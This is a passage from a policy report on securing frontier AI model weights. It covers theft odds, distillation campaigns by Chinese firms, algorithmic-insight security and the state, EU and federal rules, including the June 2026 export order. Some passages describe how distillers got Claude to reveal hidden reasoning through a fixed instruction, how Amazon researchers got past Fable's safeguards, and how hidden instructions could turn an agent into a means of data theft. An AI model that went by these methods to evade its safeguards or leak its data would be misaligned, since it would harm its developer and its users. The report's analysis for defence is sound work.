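Confirming that a company had reached the goal would also be hard. To be 95 per cent confident that a full-strength attack fails at least nine times in ten, a tester would need 29 attacks in a row to fail, which would take more than seven years at one exercise per quarter. Even then, an exercise that lasts a few weeks is weak evidence of how the defences would hold against a billion-dollar operation that lasts for years. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is an aim, and outsiders would have no good reason to believe a company that claimed to have reached it.

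Sceptics can point to a long record of breaches at targets with strong reasons to protect themselves. Intruders or leakers have obtained hacking tools from the NSA and the CIA, and attackers have got into Iran's nuclear programme. Ladish said in 2024 that states had probably stolen model weights already, and Dean reports a strong consensus in one workshop poll that a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. Neither is direct evidence of a theft. The historical record is also biased, because secrets that stay safe do not make the news. Most of the famous losses were of documents or programs, which are far smaller than a two-terabyte file of model weights stored in only a few places.

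Much of the disagreement depends on what "in use" means. If the model answers millions of customers over the internet, the sceptics are probably right, at least with 2026 technology. Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that no reliable defence existed for that case. If a few hundred researchers use the model inside one isolated site, with a very low limit on outgoing data, an 80 per cent chance is not absurd. But nobody has built such a site and tested it against a state. The sceptics also doubt that companies would accept the rules, and this is harder to answer than their doubt about the technology, because the most profitable models are the ones customers can reach.

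### What partial protection buys

A defence that will eventually fail can still be worth having. If a state has a 10 per cent chance each month of stealing a model, the developer has a 28 per cent chance of keeping it safe for a year. If better security cuts the monthly chance to 2 per cent, the developer's chance rises to 78 per cent, and the average wait before a theft rises from 10 months to 50. By then the developer will have replaced the model several times. The delay matters less if an old model can still help someone build a weapon, but even then it gives governments time to prepare vaccines or fix software.

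A company that moves from SL3 to SL4 is still not safe from the leading states, but its model becomes harder to steal. A state that wants the model must give up another of its top targets or risk some of its best zero-days. Less capable states may be unable to steal it at all.

Detecting a theft lets the company close the route before the thief returns for the next model, and lets the government respond, though it does not recover the weights. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI systems as their most important priority. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing, and they disclose that several recommendations could expand its market. Deterrence is not among those they list, so this ranking is less open to suspicion than some others. But a threat to punish theft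 only works if somebody notices the theft and can show who did it. States have usually been willing to risk getting caught spying, so the threat would have to be unusually convincing.

### AI on both sides

AI has already changed how attackers and defenders work. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional committee in June that groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used AI agents at every stage of their operations, from studying the target to extracting the data. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Dean notes that the CyBench puzzles are much easier than the average real attack, but the simulated network is closer to one.

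Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a group of six large AI developers, told Congress that none of this was an unexpected jump, citing a forecast that scores on a software engineering test would reach 87 per cent in early 2026. Most leading models scored around 80 and Mythos scored 93. Fixing ordinary bugs is a different skill from breaking into networks, so the forecast is weak evidence about hacking. The history of zero-days is more relevant. An AI system found one flaw in a widely used database in 2024. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with the models of the time, and Google's system found about 20.

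For an operation that already has 1,000 experts, AI's main benefit may be freeing some of them for other operations. States run few top-priority operations partly because skilled people are scarce. If agents do most of the routine work, a state could attack ten AI companies with the effort it once needed for two, and companies that were once too low a priority to attack would no longer be safe. States with fewer experts gain even more from AI.

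Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and attackers can no longer use a flaw once it is fixed. Suppose a state holds 50 zero-days in the software that guards a model. If the company finds and fixes 80 per cent of them, the state still has ten, which might be enough to get through several layers. If the company fixes 96 per cent, the state has two. The last few flaws therefore matter most, and they are presumably the hardest to find.

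Frontier developers have a head start because they can use their strongest models to find flaws in their own code before anyone else has those models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme extend some of this head start to other trusted defenders. But defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Nevo warns that they are usually slower than attackers to adopt new tools, because they have to evaluate a change, get approval and install it on systems that people depend on, while an attacker can use a flaw straight away. Small suppliers with few security staff will probably be slowest, and the F-35 thieves got in through such companies.

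More secure software would also push states towards weaknesses that AI can't fix, such as a weak circuit in a chip that is already in a server, or an administrator willing to take a bribe. AI can help to detect the bribed administrator, because it can read far more of the logs than people could.

The agents that do this work need limits as well. Meserole describes a "lethal trifecta" in which an agent can read private data, take in outside material and send messages out. An attacker who hides instructions in the outside material could make such an agent steal the data. The suggested remedy for high-risk uses is to give no single agent all three abilities, which makes agents less useful. An agent that only searches the logs of a weight enclave could work without sending anything out, but one that also warns the security team needs a channel, which the company would have to make very narrow.

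## What weight security leaves exposed: outputs and know-how

The controls described so far protect the weights. A rival without a copy of them can still train its own model on a hosted model's answers, or learn how the developer built the hosted model. One objection to spending heavily on weight security is therefore that a rival who can't steal the weights will get much the same capability anyway.

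### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. To distill a competitor's hosted model, a company first collects the kind of tasks it wants its student to do better, say 100,000 programming problems. It sends them to the teacher, saves the replies and throws out the bad ones, such as code that fails its tests. Then it trains the student to predict each token of the remaining replies, adjusting its weights in small steps as in ordinary training.

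Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the teacher gives "mat" a 60 per cent probability and "rug" 40 per cent. A saved reply contains only the word the teacher picked, so the student needs many similar replies to learn that "rug" was nearly as likely. Someone who has the teacher's weights can read off both probabilities and train on them directly, using the loss

L = −(0.6 × log q(mat) + 0.4 × log q(rug))

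where q is the student's probability for each word. This loss is lowest when the student also gives 60 and 40 per cent. A thief with the weights can therefore distil a model much more efficiently than a customer can, and nobody can close the thief's account.

Distillers particularly want the reasoning a model writes out before its answer (its chain of thought), because a student model can learn the method from it as well as the result. Anthropic normally gives customers only a summary of this reasoning, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two ways Chinese companies got around this. Alibaba got Claude to write its reasoning into the visible answer by adding a fixed instruction to every request. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its hidden reasoning, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn the reference back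 into text.

The teacher model can also grade answers. In an earlier campaign, described in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria. Those scores could then guide the student model's reinforcement learning.

The student model ends up with different weights and may have a different design. It learns best what the teacher's replies demonstrate and is unlikely to match the teacher on tasks unlike those, though general reasoning seems to transfer more broadly. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the saved exchanges contain little about either. It also says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the student. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making these claims, but if both hold up, distillation spreads some of the teacher's danger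 as well as its commercial value.

None of the technical controls on weights prevents this. A distiller receives genuine answers, so a server that checks whether the model really produced them would pass every one. An egress limit doesn't help either, because distillation can use a very small share of a service's output. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over three months. At 500 tokens each, they would total about 75 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what a service producing a trillion tokens a day sends out in that time.

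### The September 2026 warning

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory naming six China-based companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (NSA, 2026). The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting no later than the end of 2024. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

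The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and sent requests through "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell access and hide who is using it. One company switched its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Anthropic announced Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Fable 5's answers could have contributed only to the last stages of K3's training.

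The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million figure for training its V3 model misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies give no cost estimate of their own, and that they say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns but offer no direct evidence that it ran them.

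Two days later Anthropic published its own figures in a report on seven Chinese developers. Five of them are also in the advisory, and the other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime. The report doesn't mention StepFun, which the advisory includes, and it gives totals for five of the seven developers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
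| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic's earlier disclosure attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, about an eightieth of the July figure. But the totals are a poor measure of how much training data each company obtained. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but may have used others only to answer customers.

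China's government rejects the accusations. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own efforts (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry had taken a similar line over Kimi K3, denying any distillation from American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

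The ministry has a point about double standards, since authors and publishers are suing American developers for training on their work without permission, but this doesn't bear on whether the distillation happened. Some evidence that it did comes from China. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a study led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who got several Chinese models to drop their trained identities. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then called itself Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. This is only suggestive, because a model could pick up such statements from chatbot transcripts on the public web. Anthropic can see the traffic directly, but it has to infer who is behind the proxies, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Large-scale distillation still looks very likely, but it is far less clear how much of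 the Chinese models' quality comes from it.

To defend against distillation, developers mostly have to work out who their customers are. They can look for accounts that run around the clock or reach their maximum usage on the first day. Anthropic demands proof of identity from suspicious users and bans those who don't provide it. However, when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. The agencies suggest secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers, which would be harder for them to notice and avoid than a ban. But honest customers whose heavy use looked suspicious would also get worse answers, and nobody would tell them why.

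A developer can make some abilities much harder to distil. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, but Anthropic's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. So a distiller blocked by one developer's safeguards can still get a similar ability from a competitor's model.

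### Why know-how is harder to guard

The other thing that weight security leaves exposed is what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after t months a developer needs only this fraction of the original computing:

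2^(−t/8)

At that rate, a company two years behind in technique that stole everything it was missing could, in principle, match its old performance with one-eighth of the chips. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers have published many of the improvements and a rival would already have them. Still, stolen know-how makes a shortage of chips less serious, whereas stolen weights are useless without chips to run them.

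An insight may fit in a few lines of code. Two kilobytes of notes, a billionth the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples, would take less than half a second to send under an egress limit of 37 kilobits per second. The insight could also leak without crossing the network, if someone glances at a screen or an employee says too much to a friend at another company.

The study lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories, compared with 38 for weights, and defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for the same five classes of attacker. The levels build on weight security, partly because someone who obtains the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them. A company can aim for different levels on the two scales. RAND's example is a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after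 the weights.

ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as giving people access only to what they need. ISL3 adds formal classification of documents, a programme against insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers. At ISL4 and ISL5 researchers might have to work in isolated, shielded buildings, pass government-standard vetting, and accept limits on travel, remote work and whom they talk to.

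| Measure | For weights | For insights |
|---|---|---|
| Central storage behind a narrow interface | Lets people use the model without copying it | Of little use, since researchers have to understand a technique to work with it |
| Egress limit | Can stretch a theft to months | Almost no effect |
| Fewer people with access | A few dozen may be enough | Many researchers need some of the knowledge, so the company divides it among them |
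| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Strictest for those who can copy the file | Has to cover a much larger group |
| Shielded buildings and supplier checks | Needed at the higher levels | Needed at the higher levels too |

The central principle for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Suppose a company has 500 researchers and ten important techniques. If everyone knows all ten, a spy can get them all by recruiting one person, but if each group of 50 knows only one technique, that recruit can give away only one. The drawback is that an engineer who has worked out why a training run keeps failing may not be allowed to tell another team with the same problem.

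RAND expects this conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights, which seems right. This is also a reason to protect the weights first, because a company can put them behind an interface without disrupting most research. It can then strictly limit knowledge of the few techniques that would help a rival most to the staff who need it. Linwei Ding stole know-how of roughly this kind from Google, and controls on weights would not have stopped him.

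### How much a theft would change

What a thief gains from a stolen model depends on what the thief could have used instead. One rough way to measure it is in time:

months gained = lead over the best alternative + months before release − months the theft takes

The best alternative might be an open-weight model or one the thief has built, with or without distillation. Published estimates of the American lead over China are rough. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The same article cites Stanford's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. It also reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, matched Claude Opus 4.8 at working as an agent.

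These comparisons are between countries rather than between closed and open models, but GLM-5.2's weights are open, so the two gaps are probably similar. The comparison with Opus also leaves out Anthropic's stronger Mythos class, and developers on both sides have released newer models since June. Six to nine months is a reasonable working figure for the lead over the best open-weight model, though the true lead could be considerably shorter or longer. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thinks China may well have very good models it has not shown anyone.

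Delaying the theft of a released model can be nearly as good as preventing it. A thief who is six to nine months behind and needs a month to copy a newly released model and get it running gains five to eight months. If an egress limit stretches the theft to 185 days, the gain falls to between zero and three months.

The thief's shortage of chips reduces the gain further. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips needed for a competitive frontier model. A shortage would limit wide public use of a stolen model much more than use by a hacking unit. Using the model to speed up AI research falls somewhere in between, since both the AI agents and their experiments need chips. The thief could distil the stolen model into a smaller one that needs less computing power to run, but distilling it takes computing power too.

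So the objection is fairly strong for a public model that is only slightly ahead. A commercial rival can distil much of what it wants from such a model, at far less risk than breaking into a data centre. But distillation hasn't eliminated the lead. If the agencies are right that the campaigns began by late 2024, they had been running for about a year and a half when Sacks still saw a gap of at least six months. Some Chinese models may have caught up on particular tasks, but distilling a model evidently doesn't give a rival everything that having the original would.

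The objection is weakest for models that outsiders can't query. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public, and an unreleased model gives a distiller even less to work with. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, a thief who steals it at the start gains an extra four months. Those months could matter more than four later ones if the thief uses the model for AI research before anyone else outside the company has access. Only a well-equipped thief, such as another AI developer, could do that research, and a criminal gang almost certainly couldn't.

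Distillation also misses abilities that the developer's classifiers block customers from using. Zhipu couldn't get Fable's hacking skills from Fable's answers, but a thief with the weights could use those skills directly. For someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a power grid, access to blocked abilities probably matters more than the model's general lead.

A thief that is itself a large developer, with good models and plenty of computing power, may gain more from stealing know-how than weights, because know-how improves every model it trains afterwards. Weight theft is the larger loss when the model is well ahead of anything the thief can download, query or build, and the thief has enough chips for what it plans to do. It is also the larger loss when the model has a dangerous ability that its owner has kept out of the model's public answers.

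A model can move out of these categories as it ages. Once open-weight models can do everything it does, including dangerous tasks, a stolen copy adds very little, and the developer could reasonably move its strictest protection to newer models. The developer would first need to test the dangerous abilities separately, because an open-weight model that matches the old one at programming may still be well behind it at designing a pathogen.

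## What governments require and what help they offer

Governments can influence how developers guard their weights by imposing duties, offering help or controlling exports. State laws in California and New York mostly require developers to describe their own security and then follow that description. Federal help is voluntary. Export control had the most abrupt effect. A licence order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for 19 days, though it did little to make their weights harder to steal.

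### Duties that rest on a company's own promises

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires some AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must include the developer's practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The requirement applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

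The act sets no minimum standard for these practices and does not specify which kinds of attacker they must stop. A company could comply fully by writing a framework that defends only against amateurs and then following it. A cautious company has a reason to promise less, because the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if it does not do what it promised. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered.

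The duty to publish still has some value, because a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic would have to justify a change like the one that removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers, unless it could argue that the change wasn't material. Companies may redact details that would help an attacker, but they must keep the full text for five years.

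The act doesn't define "unreleased", but its wording better fits the reading that the company hasn't published the weights. On that reading, the rule covers almost every closed model on sale. If the word instead describes models that haven't launched yet, the rule would stop applying just as a model goes onto thousands of servers.

The bigger gap is in incident reporting. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the definition covers unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A company that discovers that a foreign intelligence agency has copied its best model may therefore not have to report the theft until somebody is hurt. The definition's other categories, such as a model deceiving its developer, would rarely cover a covert theft by people.

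New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature first passed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes that version as requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections and barring the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The governor then negotiated an amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the earlier text and copied California's rule on weights almost word for word. It also copied California's narrow definition of a reportable theft, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report one.

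New York may yet go further than California, because its law creates an AI office within the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Alston & Bird, the department is responsible for issuing rules and setting standards for the safety of frontier models. If that power extends to security, the office could set minimum protections for weights without a new law.

### The European security goal

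The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs the code sets a "security goal" specifying which attackers it intends to stop, and chooses protections to match. These include measures against unauthorised network access and insiders, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). For unreleased weights, ASIS International lists three measures: a register of the devices that hold them, a ban on copying them to unmanaged devices, and limits on physical access.

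The developer still sets its own target, as in California, but it must also reduce the risk from theft to an acceptable level. This requirement constrains developers if the European Commission is willing to dispute what they call acceptable. The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it covers backups of retired models. The code exempts a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, and the scope of this exemption depends heavily on whether the developer compares dangerous abilities separately.

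The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Signing the act's Code of Practice is voluntary, but CSET notes that it brings a presumption of conformity with the act. Other companies must show that they comply in some other way. The code's drafters wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be bound. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The threat of losing the European market should worry a large developer far more than a $1 million fine.

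| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Duty on weights | Describe security practices and follow them | The same, "in detail" | Define a security goal and meet it |
| Who sets the level | The company | The company, unless the new office sets rules | The company, but the remaining risk must be acceptable |
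| Who enforces it | State Attorney General | State Attorney General, for certain duties | European Commission |

Congress has not settled on a federal equivalent. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes two bills. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would introduce transparency rules, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. The first bill's value for weight security would depend on whether auditors have to examine how well models are protected from theft, which is a different test from whether they are secure against misuse.

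### Help for willing companies

Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is the main federal offer of help. It gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the country's most advanced AI. The NSA was to act through its AI Security Center. The memorandum names distillation as one of the threats, and lists what the partnerships may include:

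- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in attacking AI systems
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

These match many of the things companies lack. For example, an intelligence agency may know that attackers have broken into a supplier long before the supplier does. The list resembles parts of Nevo's proposed national sprint, but section 4(c) has no budget of its own, and the word "may" lets the agencies decide how much help to provide.

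The deadline was 3 October. The memorandum doesn't require the agencies to publish the partnerships, and both sides have reasons to keep the details secret, so outsiders will find the partnerships hard to judge. The agencies' September advisory on distillation gave companies useful intelligence on one of the threats in section 4(c), but it was a public warning that didn't depend on a partnership. The reviews reported on 4 December still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

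The government may have too few specialists to help companies protect their AI, because the same few also have to help the government adopt it. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the AI Security Center was also advising on how to run commercial models on the most highly classified networks, and that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had lost about a third of its staff in a year.

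Companies may also hesitate to accept because the memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or alter an AI system the military depends on unless the government approves. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, describes this mix of research partnerships and contract penalties as a way for the government to gain leverage over technology it can't build itself.

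Anthropic has a particular reason to be wary because the Pentagon had already designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company in that position might welcome a warning about Chinese hackers but not want the Pentagon's own agencies to inspect its network or advise on which employees to trust. Government help with vetting would be easier to accept if the law barred agencies from using what they learn against a company in a contract dispute.

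### Early access and new copies

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, agencies are to build a classified benchmark of how well models can hack, and the director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

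The order mostly addresses what a model can do once people have it, and doesn't require developers to meet any standard for guarding weights. It could even increase the risk of theft, depending on what "access" means, which the order doesn't specify. Government testers can send requests to a model on the developer's servers without creating a new copy, but running it on a classified network with no outside connection requires copying the weights onto government machines.

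A short stay on a well-guarded network would add little risk. Suppose a government site has a 5 per cent chance of losing a model over a full year. If the chance is spread evenly, a copy that stays for 30 days adds

1 − 0.95^(30/365) ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4 per cent. If the agency keeps the copy for a year, it adds the full 5 per cent. The order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, but it doesn't mention deleting copies afterwards. Those 30 days also come before release, when a stolen model gives a rival the longest head start.

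Government sites may well be safer than a company's, because their staff have clearances and the most sensitive networks are isolated. But thieves or leakers have taken hacking tools from the NSA and the CIA, and an agency that tests every leading developer's models would become a single target as valuable as several companies. NSPM-11 also orders shared exchanges of AI models across several government enclaves, which are meant to help agencies use AI but could increase the number of copies of each model.

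A related danger, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that federal systems would collect sensitive details about many models along with data on cyber threats. A report on how to get a model to write a working exploit is small enough to leak through almost any egress limit. It would help someone who already has the weights, and perhaps someone with only an account.

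Remote testing would avoid most of the problem with copies. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises government partners early access, staff to work alongside them, and a large allocation of computing power. This suggests that much of the testing could happen on machines Anthropic controls. Some tests would still need a classified setting because the questions are secret. For those, the government could use one isolated site, count the copies, and confirm to the developer when it has deleted them.

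How the scheme works in practice is hard to check. De Mooy reports that the White House decided to keep the framework secret, and that about 100 organisations had access to the restricted models, with no published criteria for selecting the organisations. They can use the models but don't hold the weights, so their access mainly adds accounts that an attacker could hijack rather than copies of the weights that someone could steal.

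### The licence order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on Tuesday 9 June, and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export either model to any country or release it to any foreign person, including inside the United States. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive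 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards.

The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. To comply, it locked out its own foreign employees and suspended both models for everyone that day, even though the letter didn't order it to cut off Americans. Its other models stayed online.

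Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department fairly regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

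Anthropic argued that the finding didn't justify the response. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same demonstration. A Chinese agency would therefore have gained nothing new from this particular trick. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government may also have had concerns beyond the Amazon report. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026).

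The two sides negotiated daily. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the permission extended to their foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter cited "significant progress" in the talks and stated that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and found appropriate safeguards in place. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

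On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

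The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries but applied the restriction to all foreigners. Six days after the order, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether the department had followed the required interagency and public-notice process. Kessler said in July that this kind of order needed no interagency review.

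Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises a more basic doubt about whether giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an export. The deemed-export rule restricts the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a customer who receives an answer never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The department might reply that a customer can distil the model from its answers, but the rules don't treat giving someone a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code. At least one lawsuit, filed on 23 June, challenged the order on these grounds.

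The argument would be much stronger for the weights themselves, because someone who has them has the technology. The essay concludes that giving a person access to weights probably is a release. But no entry on the control list specifically covered weights, because the government had rescinded the 2025 rule that would have created one. The order therefore applied export law to customers' access to answers, where it fitted worst.

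Even a sound licence rule would do little against theft, because spies would not apply for one. It could stop a company from sending weights to a foreign data centre without review, and it would give prosecutors another charge. Developers mainly learned from the June order that the government could take a product off the market overnight. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models".

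### Should the standards be mandatory?

Neuberger thinks developers could do much more and that governments should require it. One reason for a requirement, which Nevo points out, is that much of the benefit of better security goes to people other than the company paying for it. The Congressional Research Service notes that voluntary schemes also have gaps if a major developer declines to take part. After the June episode, Anthropic wrote that rules for frontier models should be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". A rule that binds every leading American company would at least keep those that invest in security from losing ground to domestic rivals that don't, though foreign rivals would be unaffected.

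The cost objection is stronger at higher security levels. The largest developers can afford SL3 and have already built part of it. SL5 is far more expensive, and nobody has shown that it works. A law requiring SL5 next year would either stop companies from running their best models or push regulators to accept weaker security labeled as SL5.

Critics are right that fixed rules age quickly. A law that had made confidential computing mandatory as soon as products appeared, for example, would now be requiring systems that researchers have defeated with cheap equipment and physical access. Thresholds based on training compute age too. If the computing needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, then after two years a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with

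10²⁶ ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10²⁵ calculations

which is well below California's line. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to such definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

A better law would set the goal and let an agency update the methods. For instance, it could require a developer with a model above a certain level of danger to be able to stop theft by criminal groups and insiders, and to have an independent team test this every year. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have this kind of power to set and enforce standards. De Mooy points out that export rules have long published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Weight security could work the same way, with the list of attackers a company must stop made public and the test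 results kept confidential.

The worry about state control over private research is harder to answer. At the highest levels, officials might decide who may work on a model, and a government that disliked a company's politics could delay its clearances. Kessler told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". But the events of June suggest that voluntary rules don't keep the state out. Anthropic lost two products through a private letter, with no published criteria and no set route of appeal. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, also without a law requiring it. A published standard with deadlines, written reasons and an independent appeal would give officials less room to act arbitrarily.

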